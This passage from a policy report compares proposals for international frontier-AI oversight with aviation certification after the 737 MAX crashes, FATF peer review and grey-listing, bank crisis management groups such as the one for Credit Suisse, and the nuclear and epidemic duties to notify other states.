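EASA's order also covered foreign airlines flying into the EU. The agency's stated reasons included the similarity between the crashes and its lack of direct access to the investigation. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France for analysis instead of to the United States.

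The FAA had argued that it had no evidence from the crash to justify grounding the aircraft. That standard of proof was defensible, but it meant that passengers bore the risk until there was evidence. EASA grounded the aircraft on a suspicion that turned out to be right.

### What the joint review found

In April 2019 the FAA set up a joint review with experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. In October the reviewers reported that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Separate groups had received fragments of information, so nobody at the FAA could easily see what the whole system did. The reviewers also found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project, and they saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react faster and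 more accurately than many did.

Frontier AI has a similar weakness. A developer knows its model far better than any authority does, and could accurately describe every component without showing how the components behave together. An authority should therefore test the complete system, including the tools and permissions that agents will have when deployed.

ICAO's audits had not prevented any of this. The United States scored well above the world average, and probably deserved to, because most of its system worked. An audit that checks whether an authority has procedures for approving aircraft is unlikely to find one badly understood piece of software. Auditors of AI authorities should also pick a few approved models and repeat the authority's work on them.

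The review is an encouraging precedent, because the United States let Chinese officials examine an American regulator's work during a trade war. But it did so only after two crashes, when other countries could keep Boeing's aircraft out of their airspace.

### Trust returned one regulator at a time

The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX on 18 November 2020. Many authorities would have followed quickly before 2019, but this time the larger ones wanted to check the changes themselves.

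| Authority | Return to service |
|---|---|
| United States | November 2020 |
| Brazil | November 2020 |
| Canada | January 2021 |
| EU and Britain | January 2021 |
| Australia | February 2021 |
| India | August 2021 |
| China | Technical approval in December 2021; passenger flights from January 2023 |

Canada and the EU also set different conditions from the FAA. Both let pilots disconnect a stall warning that was sounding falsely, and the EU temporarily barred the MAX from some high-precision landings. China's longer delay may have had as much to do with its relations with the United States as with engineering.

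Mutual recognition saved other authorities much work for years, but it also spread the FAA's mistake to almost every market. Regulators kept relying on the FAA's certification after the first crash, when caution would have saved lives, and stopped within three days of the second. They didn't need permission from ICAO or the FAA because each had kept the power to close its own airspace. An AI agreement should explicitly protect an equivalent power for each state and require the home authority to share its risk estimates with every state that relies on its certificates. If foreign regulators had seen the FAA's risk estimate in 2018, some might have grounded the MAX before the second crash.

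The home authority is not always the last to act. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day.

Suspending an AI model could be easier than grounding the MAX, because a host authority can tell a developer to stop serving customers in its territory within hours, and customers may be able to switch to a rival. It could also be harder, because an AI incident can be harder to notice than a crash. Nobody in Australia noticed an AI agent in the Medicare portal. Regulators also can't count the copies of an open model the way they can count grounded aircraft.

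### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organization modelled on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. They cite aviation's safety record as a reason for optimism, since accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though airlines carried several thousand times as many passengers. Better engines, radar and training account for much of the improvement, so the figures don't show how much shared rules contributed.

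The organisation would certify a state if its laws met the standard and its authority could enforce them. In one version, the state would license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations
- companies that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies and would have to report customers who trained frontier models. A state without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself. This would suit small countries better than ICAO's model, because they would not have to build an expensive authority to oversee one or two firms.

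Certification would cover only civilian AI, as the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. A state could therefore pass its audit while its army ran a dangerous model that no auditor had seen. Schwab and colleagues note that AI laws often exclude defence and national security, and that the rules for these areas are often unpublished.

### How the trade rules would draw states in

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the regime by agreeing on minimum standards and setting up the organisation. These players would ban AI-based imports from uncertified states, and perhaps chip sales to them, which would give other states a commercial reason to join.

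In an invented example, State D earns $100 million a year from exports that contain its own AI, and meeting the standard would cost it $30 million a year. States A and B are the ones from the Kestrel example, and State E is another importer.

| Certified states | D's sales to them | D's annual loss if it stays out | Cheaper choice for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $10 million | $10 million | Stay out |
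| B and E | $25 million | $25 million | Stay out |
| A, B and E | $60 million | $60 million | Join |
| B and E, after A has left | $25 million | $25 million | Leave |

State D joins only when access to the certified states' combined market is worth more to it than the cost of compliance. By joining, it enlarges the group, so the next state has more to lose by staying out. This process can also reverse. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, other states could follow, which would weaken the agreement or end it.

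The example leaves out some important motives. D might value safety for its own sake, or fear losing access to chips more than losing exports. A state with no AI exports would lose nothing from the import ban, so it would join only for the chips, the technical help or the protection.

Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. But governments may accept trade penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, so adding penalties to an unpopular treaty might do less than the research suggests. Trager and colleagues also argue that trade law would allow the bans under its exceptions for safety and security, as long as the bans are not disguised protectionism.

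The import ban looks hard to carry out because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a product such as a washing machine. Aircraft are easier to check, since each carries a registration mark that identifies the authority responsible for it. Trager and colleagues point to methods for tracking digital files and concede that controls on software would have to develop further. A ban on selling the models themselves would be simpler and closer to aviation practice.

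### Can it work with so few producers?

Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, so a small number of producers does not by itself rule out an aviation-style system for AI. The bigger difference between the two industries is that most countries have airlines that want to fly abroad. ICAO's standards therefore matter to nearly every government, because a bad rating hurts its airlines. Few countries have a frontier AI developer with foreign sales to lose.

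Trager and colleagues reply that the interests overlap anyway. States with leading developers want access to foreign markets, and the other states want safe models and better access to the technology. Trager and colleagues propose giving both groups seats on the organisation's board. This explains why host states would join, but not how they would penalise a leading producer.

In March 2019, regulators, even in countries allied with the United States, suspended the Boeing 737 MAX without declaring the whole American certification system unfit or banning all American aircraft. Host authorities could agree on similar rules for AI, setting out what evidence justifies suspending a single model, what the developer must do to bring it back, and how the authorities will share the tests. This would put pressure on the home authority without cutting anyone off from all American AI.

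### Can it work without the great powers?

Trager and colleagues concede that the most powerful states have less of a common interest in AI than in aviation or in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They would leave inspections to national authorities to limit spying. They also suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states and setting up the body without a treaty.

The proposal also allows for a club of like-minded states to start first, and aviation offers some support for that. The Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, 23 years after the organisation began work. But the United States, the largest aircraft producer, was a member from the start. An AI body without the United States would lack the state whose developers it most needed to cover.

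Scientists and companies have supported later proposals more readily than the two governments have. In 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Venice and called for an international body that would eventually audit national AI rules. Their statement, reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also recommends mutual recognition and suggests making market access depend on compliance. In May 2026, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* reported that OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States, with China as a member.

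The call that Norway and Finland published in September 2026 also raises the idea of a new institution under the UN. It would write standards, help check compliance and convene governments once AI passed certain capability thresholds, which the call does not define. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Britain, France, the United States and China were not among the signatories.

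Regroup Playbook would follow the Chicago bargain by setting shared safety rules for everyone and leaving chips and export controls to separate deals. This seems the most promising route, but AI offers fewer subjects that countries can easily agree on than aviation did. Fiorello La Guardia, then mayor of New York and a US delegate, joked in Chicago that "everybody is against bad weather". Sharing weather reports gave no country an advantage over another, but a rival that sees the results of a model's hacking tests also learns how useful the model would be as a weapon. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law in Singapore, argues that the United States and China have to develop safeguards first and that an ICAO-like agency could bring in other countries later.

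### Can the standards keep up?

A new ICAO standard takes about two years from first proposal to adoption, and states then need time to change their laws. That is slow for AI. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example of a licensing threshold, and California and New York have since chosen a threshold a hundred times higher.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists quickly changing risks among the main challenges for such a body. Trager and colleagues reply that a private organisation or a public-private partnership could revise its rules faster than a treaty body, and that certified states could be required to have laws that adapt just as quickly. An agreement could also set lasting duties, such as independent testing, and let technical staff update the tests and thresholds every few months.

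Secrecy makes standards harder to update. A good threshold may depend on a training method that one company has just discovered, and its government won't want to share it. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could sometimes consider a state's recommended standard without hearing the technical reasons. The 737 MAX case is a reason not to do this often, because foreign regulators had relied on an FAA judgement without seeing the analysis behind it.

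### What happens when someone copies a model?

Unlike an airliner, an AI model can be copied over the internet. If a model is stolen or openly published, anyone with enough computing power can run it in a country that no organisation has certified, and an import ban would not stop them. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. A company with that view may publish its models' weights regardless of what foreign markets require.

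Trager and colleagues would therefore regulate before and during training, when a developer still needs a large data centre, and would require strong protection against theft. Belfield puts more weight on his plan to restrict advanced chips to certified states. Each chip would have a unique number, and inspectors would check whether a random sample of chips were still in their recorded locations. He thinks the chip supply is easier to control than nuclear materials, because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies.

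These controls would limit who can train new frontier models but could not recall existing ones. They would also weaken over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $10 million in four years, within reach of many more organisations. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered computers, would undermine his plan. Certification could still give governments some time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets before more people can build or run such a model.

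## Finance: peer review of national rules and crisis groups for global banks

ICAO's audits have force because the United States and the EU can bar an airline from their markets. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body that Trager and colleagues also used as a model, has a similar effect because private banks become wary of any country it names.

Finance also has standing groups in which the home and host authorities of one large bank prepare together for its failure. In March 2023 one of these groups had a plan nearly ready for Credit Suisse, but Switzerland took a different approach.

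### How a recommendation becomes hard to ignore

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris in 1989. Under its 40 Recommendations, states should, for example, find out who really owns a company and make banks check their customers' identities. The Recommendations are not law, but more than 200 jurisdictions belong to FATF's network, most of them through regional bodies (FATF, 2026). Members accept mutual evaluation, in which officials from other states assess how well a country applies the standards.

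The assessors read the country's laws, then spend about two weeks there questioning police, prosecutors, supervisors and bankers. They rate the laws and their results separately.

| | Law on paper | Results |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessors rate | Each of the 40 Recommendations | 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and punish money laundering |
| Possible ratings | Compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant | High, substantial, moderate, low |
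| A similar question about Kestrel's home state | Does the law require independent tests of frontier models? | Has the authority ever caught a bad test and made a developer repeat it? |

In the previous round of evaluations, a "low" rating on six of the 11 outcomes was enough to send a country for closer review, however good its laws were.

FATF's plenary, the meeting of all its members, adopts each report. Countries with weak ratings have to report back more often. The plenary adopted the first two reports of the current round in October 2025, and each country now gets a roadmap of the most important changes it needs and three years to make them (FATF, 2025).

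A regional group of reviewers examines the weakest countries. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, the reviewers consider both laws and results, and if a country's progress is too slow, they draw up an action plan with it. The country's leaders commit to the plan, and FATF adds the country to its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. A separate black list names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks all states to apply stricter checks to business with black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.

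FATF makes no such request about grey-listed countries. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' duties come from US law, and that grey-listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer with a link to the country. But regulators can fine a bank heavily for handling criminal money, so banks have their own reasons to ask more questions, delay payments or close accounts when a country is listed. These responses penalize the country without FATF having to persuade any government to do so.

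### Côte d'Ivoire's two years on the grey list

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024 after finding weaknesses in how the country detected and prevented illicit transactions. The government agreed to an action plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the government then strengthened its supervision of banks, improved access to information on who owns companies, and cooperated more with foreign investigators. Investigations and prosecutions for money laundering also increased.

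On 19 June 2026, FATF decided that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed its plan. It did not remove the country from the list until 30 October, because experts first had to visit and check that the reforms were in use and likely to last. An AI regime would need the same kind of check, because a parliament could pass a template law in a week to get off a list before the country had inspectors who knew how to test an AI model.

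Countries can return to the list after leaving it. Iraq did so in June 2026, eight years after leaving FATF's monitoring, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*. The new action plan includes more investigations and prosecutions as well as new laws.

### What listing costs a country

The best-known estimate is that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. It comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because many things affect both a country's capital inflows and its chance of being listed, the paper used machine learning to select controls from a large set of economic and political variables.

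The true effect is probably smaller than the estimate, since many developing countries receive little more than that in an ordinary year. FATF also tends to list countries with weak courts, corruption or political trouble. These problems would put off investors anyway, and statistical methods can't control for the ones nobody has measured.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Grey-listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The study counts payments, not the amount of money moved, so it neither confirms nor refutes the IMF figure. It suggests that listing disrupts incoming payments without cutting a country off.

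The threat seems to get governments to act. By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112, of which 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to FATF figures reproduced in SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*. But these figures count completed reforms, and a country can complete them without reducing money laundering.

### Good laws, weak results and unequal treatment

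FATF's 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that results lagged well behind. Outside pressure evidently changes laws faster than it improves enforcement. The gap between laws and results is widest in poor states. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that assessors had rated 84% of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries as low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

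A rich country can have the same problem. In 2016 assessors rated the United States non-compliant with the Recommendation on company ownership. FATF raised the rating to largely compliant in 2024, after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners. A year later, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from that requirement. FATF adopted a new evaluation in October 2026 and plans to publish it in December. The new US rating on company ownership will be a good test of whether peer reviewers mark down the most powerful member for undoing a reform they had rewarded.

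The United States was never on the grey list while it was non-compliant. FATF has listed large economies such as Türkiye and South Africa, but never a G7 country. Of the 22 jurisdictions listed in Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026), about a third were among the UN's least developed countries. Some of that share reflects real weakness, and the list also included wealthy jurisdictions such as Monaco and Kuwait. But poor states have the fewest officials to carry out an action plan, and slower payments can delay the money migrants send home.

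FATF has acknowledged the problem. In October 2024, FATF (2024) announced that it would prioritize its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will normally leave the least developed countries out of active review unless they pose a significant risk, and may give those it does review two years to make progress first. It expects this to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next cycle. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that members have since agreed to tailor evaluations to low-capacity countries.

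Politics also affects who gets listed. FATF grey-listed Pakistan in 2018 at the request of the United States. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has put Russia on neither list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. The plenary makes its listing decisions by consensus, as Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) describes for removals, so a large state can stay off the lists with the support of only a few members.

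An AI list that followed the same path would first fill up with countries with no frontier developers and few regulators. The states that host the developers would be the hardest to list. Peer review could still be useful without a list. For example, a published finding that the American authority had never repeated a developer's test would help every host authority decide how far to trust that authority.

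### How supervisors prepare for one bank's failure

Much like Kestrel, a global bank has one home authority and many host authorities. Its host authorities have more power over it than Kestrel's do, because the bank usually needs a local licence and keeps staff and money in their countries.

In ordinary times these authorities meet in a supervisory college, which the home supervisor chairs, to compare their assessments of the bank and plan inspections. A smaller crisis management group prepares for the bank's failure. It also includes central banks, finance ministries and resolution authorities, which take control of failing banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, wrote a standard that calls for such a group for every bank whose failure could damage the world economy. The G20 endorsed the standard in 2011,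 and it now applies to about 30 banks.

Each group works on a resolution plan, which sets out who would take over the bank, who would bear the losses and how its essential services would keep running. The authorities review the plan at least once a year. They also sign a cooperation agreement for that bank, covering what information they will share, when, and who may see it. National law has to permit the exchange and protect the information once it arrives. These agreements are usually statements of intent, and the home authority normally keeps the final decision.

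Without these details, an official with urgent bad news has to ask a lawyer whether she may call a foreign colleague. The AI Act already lets the Commission sign confidentiality arrangements with regulators abroad. A crisis group for each leading developer would give those arrangements a specific purpose.

### Credit Suisse had a plan, and Switzerland chose a merger

In October 2022, after rumours about Credit Suisse's solvency spread on social media, clients withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The bank survived, but a second run began on 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. According to FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, Credit Suisse was no longer viable by 19 March.

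The crisis group had been meeting intensively since the summer of 2022. FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes the group's members as the home and key host authorities. FINMA worked through technical obstacles with the Bank of England and the American Federal Reserve, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and Securities and Exchange Commission. It also worked with the group to value the bank twice, and members received near-final drafts of the legal documents.

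The plan was a "bail-in" at the top of the group. FINMA would impose losses on shareholders and convert certain bonds into new shares, so the bank would owe less and have more capital. By FINMA's valuations, Credit Suisse would have reopened with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times the level it had reported at the end of 2022. The host authorities confirmed they were ready to support the plan.

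| | The prepared plan | What happened on 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome for the bank | It reopens under new owners | UBS, its main Swiss rival, buys it |
| Shareholders | Absorb losses first | Keep shares worth about 3 billion francs |
| Bondholders | Certain bonds become shares | Holders of one class lose about 16 billion francs |
| Public support | Central bank loans if needed | Large loans, a state backstop for some of them, and a guarantee against some of UBS's losses |
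| Legal basis | Existing resolution law | A commercial merger, with emergency decrees |

Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* notes that the decrees allowed the Swiss National Bank to lend to both banks. So the home authority made emergency law to allow a different solution from the one it had spent months preparing with its foreign counterparts.

Switzerland had reasons not to close Credit Suisse. The bank's capital ratios had stayed above the legal minimum throughout, so it was not obvious that more capital would stop customers from leaving. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, would also have been blamed if the closure had failed, and she was unwilling to let her country experiment as the first to close a global bank, according to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

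The FSB concluded that the international framework was sound because it had given Switzerland a workable alternative, but it also found gaps. Plans needed more options, such as selling all or part of a bank, and a reliable source of public loans. Authorities needed to settle legal problems with cross-border bail-ins in advance, rehearse their decisions, and communicate better with countries outside the core group. In December 2023, the FSB added several of these gaps to its work programme, along with the growing speed of bank runs (FSB, 2023).

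The FSB's favourable verdict deserves some suspicion, because the FSB wrote its review in consultation with the authorities that had handled the failures, and its own members approved it. Such plans are less credible than the FSB suggests, because Switzerland avoided using its plan in the first large test and the next government will remember that. But the group's work was still useful. FINMA would have carried out the plan that day if the merger talks had failed, and its main foreign counterparts already knew what the plan involved.

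When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June 2026, other governments may have learned of it from the news. A crisis group for Kestrel could have drafted separate orders beforehand to cut its agents' internet access, suspend one version of the model, or suspend everything. Each authority would know which hospitals and banks in its country depended on the model. A minister whose only option is drastic and untried will probably look for something else, as Keller-Sutter did. State C, where the hospital was, might still be outside the group, so the members should agree in advance which of them would call State C.

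### The European Central Bank's deadline of 31 October

In 2026 bank supervisors used their existing powers against the new danger of AI models that quickly find and exploit software flaws. On 7 July the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the banks it supervises directly, which number 110 according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, gave the banks until 31 October to submit an action plan with measures, resources, named responsibilities and dates.

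In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told the banks to fix software flaws faster, improve their monitoring and check that their suppliers could keep up. Buch also told them to replace old systems and rehearse their response to fast attacks on many systems at once. To give them time, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February.

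The plans went to joint supervisory teams, in which ECB staff work with officials from national supervisors. Each team discusses the plan with its bank and monitors progress. The ECB will also compare all the plans to find common weaknesses and share its conclusions with the banks. The ECB could set a deadline less than four months away because the teams, the reporting lines and the underlying digital resilience law (DORA) already existed.

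Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks* that the request also covered the European units of the American banks JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. The ECB is a host authority for these groups, so it needed no American permission to demand a plan from those units.

InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) notes that the ECB did not intend to penalise banks that failed to comply, though it could use the plans to target those with shortcomings. The deadline was therefore less strict than it sounds, but a bank that ignored its supervisor would risk closer inspection of its other activities.

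Other central banks chose a lighter approach. On the day of the letter, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England called the ECB's warning sensible but said of his own approach that "it's not about issuing edicts". The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, emphasised responsible adoption and lighter rules for low-risk uses. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that eurozone banks had no access to Anthropic's Mythos at the time, so they could not test their defences with the model the ECB was asking them to prepare for. Buch mentioned work in the G7, the Basel Committee of bank supervisors and the FSB, but these forums had not produced a common approach.

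By October, US and European regulators were asking banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and recovery plans (Constantin, 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*, citing Reuters). In November, the ECB reported that 92% of the banks in its annual review had weaknesses in cybersecurity, the management of outside suppliers or technology controls (Bentzien, 2026, *EZB*). On 1 December, ECB supervisor Buch told the European Parliament that the ECB would examine the banks' plans and then share good practice (Canepa and Lauer, 2026, *EZB-Aufseherin Buch warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken*). It is too early to say whether the exercise has made any bank safer.

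Outside suppliers may be a bigger technical risk to banks than hackers. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents between January 2025 and September 2026, while about a fifth began at outside suppliers. Buch said that attacks had become much more frequent over the past year, which is compatible with most of them doing little damage. The ECB noted that large suppliers often have privileged access to the most capable models, and that most of them are outside the EU.

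DORA could eventually bring AI developers under financial supervision. It allows EU regulators to designate technology companies as critical to the financial system and oversee them directly. They have designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None is a specialist AI developer yet, but officials told a conference in December that they expected to add one, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

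Designation would give the EU more power over a company like Kestrel. The overseers can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, and can fine a company daily for refusing to cooperate. If Kestrel ignored a recommendation, national authorities could, as a last resort, order banks to stop using its model. A critical supplier from outside the EU must also set up a subsidiary there within a year, or banks may no longer use it. DORA covers only risks to finance, so it would not help a hospital, but it shows how a host authority can put pressure on a foreign developer through customers it already supervises.

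### What finance has that AI may lack

The ECB can compare 110 plans, spot the weak ones and tell the whole industry what it found without naming anyone. An authority with five or six frontier developers has much less to compare, and the companies would probably recognise each other in its summary. Crisis groups depend less on having many firms, because each group deals with only one. Having only a few large developers would make the groups easier to run, and the same officials could sit on most of them.

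Financial regulators also had time to settle their rules. FATF issued its first Recommendations in 1990 but did not start rating results separately until its 2013 evaluation round. Bank supervisors share definitions of capital, so when FINMA calculated 44%, the Bank of England knew what the figure meant. The AI testing institutes, by contrast, got different scores from the same model on the same questions. A Kestrel crisis group that met tomorrow could share contacts and logs, but its members might disagree about what a test result showed.

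The grey list's influence depends on banks' need for dollars, which may be the hardest condition to reproduce for AI. Most international banks need accounts at American banks to make dollar payments, and they risk losing those accounts if they seem careless about criminal money. Grey-listing a country such as Côte d'Ivoire can therefore slow payments to it. The nearest equivalents in AI are advanced chips and cloud computing, which American companies also dominate. A list of states with poor AI oversight might make those companies more careful about customers there, but it would put little pressure on the US government, and China is building its own supply of chips.

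Host states can put pressure on developers through one private intermediary of their own, the organisations that buy AI. If insurers charged a hospital more for using a model from a country with a poor peer review, or supervisors questioned a bank more closely about using one, a developer that sells access to its model would lose business without any government banning its product.

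## Nuclear accidents and epidemics: duties to notify other states

A bank's crisis group warns only its member authorities. Governments have accepted a wider duty for nuclear accidents and epidemics. The state where the danger starts must warn other states, including its rivals, usually through an international agency. Fukushima and COVID-19 have since shown how far treaties can get governments to disclose their own bad news.

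### Chernobyl and the duty that followed

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23am on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On Monday morning, radiation on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes ruled out their own reactor, used wind patterns to trace the material to the Soviet Union, and asked Moscow, which at first denied any accident. Soviet television broadcast a short statement at 9pm that day, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

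No treaty had required the Soviet Union to report the accident sooner. Governments negotiated one within five months, and it came into force on 27 October 1986, according to the official copy of the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) is the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. Both the United States and the Soviet Union signed the convention, even though the Cold War was still under way.

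The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. It covers any reactor "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste sites and transport. The state must then do two things:

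1. "Forthwith", it tells the IAEA and every state that may be affected what kind of accident has happened, when and where. The IAEA passes this on to its members and to the other parties.
2. "Promptly", it sends whatever it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation readings, protective measures and what will probably happen next. It updates this as the emergency develops.

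The state only has to send the data it has at the time, and the cause it reports may be "assumed or established". A government therefore can't delay the first notice until it understands the accident. Needing to understand the incident first is almost exactly the reason OpenAI gave for its delay over the Medicare break-in.

The duty also has weaknesses. States must give notice "forthwith", but the Convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for late notice. The state where the accident happened judges whether it could matter to other states. States can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of both when it joins. Notification is optional for other nuclear accidents, such as those involving weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers have said they will notify other states of these too.

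In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, at levels too low to harm anyone there. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none admitted to one. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied being the source. Scientists could use the monitoring data to roughly locate the release without any notification, but they couldn't make anyone explain it.

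### Testing the telephone

Every party to the Convention must have a contact point that is available continuously, and the IAEA must keep the list up to date. The agency runs exercises to test these arrangements. In the simplest, it sends a test message and sees which contact points answer promptly. Others rehearse the reporting forms or requests for help. Every few years, many countries work through a simulated accident that lasts more than a day. More than 75 countries took part in June 2025, when the exercise simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant.

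This is probably the easiest part of the nuclear system to copy. A single test message could have shown Australia beforehand that its tip-off inbox was too slow for a warning like OpenAI's.

### What the event scale adds, and Fukushima

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The country where the event happens chooses the rating, based on the harm to people and the environment, the damage inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed.

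After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down while the ratings lagged behind.

| Date in 2011 | Rating |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Japan rates the accident at reactor 1 at level 4 |
| 15 March | The head of France's nuclear regulator says publicly that the accident is at level 6 |
| 18 March | Japan raises reactors 1, 2 and 3 to level 5, the level of Three Mile Island in 1979 |
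| 12 April | Japan rates the whole accident at level 7, the level of Chernobyl |

Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March. The rating rose to level 7 because of a new estimate of the total release, but some people abroad took this to mean that the accident had suddenly got worse. Other governments had acted before the rating rose. On 16 March the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, although Japan had ordered evacuation only within 20 kilometres.

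Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the scale with letting different organisations interpret an accident quickly, without renegotiating what words mean mid-crisis. Fukushima supports the point about shared meaning but not the one about speed. Everyone knew what levels 5 and 7 meant, but nobody could tell which one applied, because the instruments were damaged and the release was still going on. The IAEA advises against using the scale to decide on emergency measures. An AI severity scale would similarly help the public, and help investigators compare cases afterwards, but a first warning should never have to wait for a rating.

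### From a list of diseases to four questions

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, runs the equivalent system for epidemics. At first, states had to report only listed diseases. *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, records that the 1969 rules listed six diseases, later cut to three: cholera, yellow fever and plague. SARS, a new respiratory disease, was not on the list when it spread through southern China in late 2002, so China broke no international reporting rule by keeping quiet about it for about three months.

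The 2005 revision replaced the list with a general test. The national authority has 48 hours to assess an urgent report, using four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state has to notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, the state always has to notify the WHO, without going through the questions. Under the amended text of the WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a state that lacks the information to answer the questions should still keep the WHO advised and consult it.

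The notice goes through a National Focal Point, an office that each state must keep reachable at all times. The WHO has matching contact points, and states confirm their details every year. A focal point must also gather information from hospitals, border posts and other ministries. The AI Act's single points of contact are similar in form, but they handle requests for enforcement and have no duty to be reachable at all times.

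The WHO can use information from news reports, doctors' networks or other governments without waiting for the state concerned to report an outbreak. It can then ask that state to verify the information, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply and whatever information it has. States should also, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours of finding an imported case, which makes an outbreak harder to hide once travellers carry it abroad. If a government turns down the WHO's offer to help assess the danger, and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states.

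In return, the WHO generally does not share a state's own notice widely until certain conditions are met, such as the disease having spread internationally. It may still give other states, in confidence, the information they need to protect themselves. A government can therefore raise an alarm early without immediate publicity.

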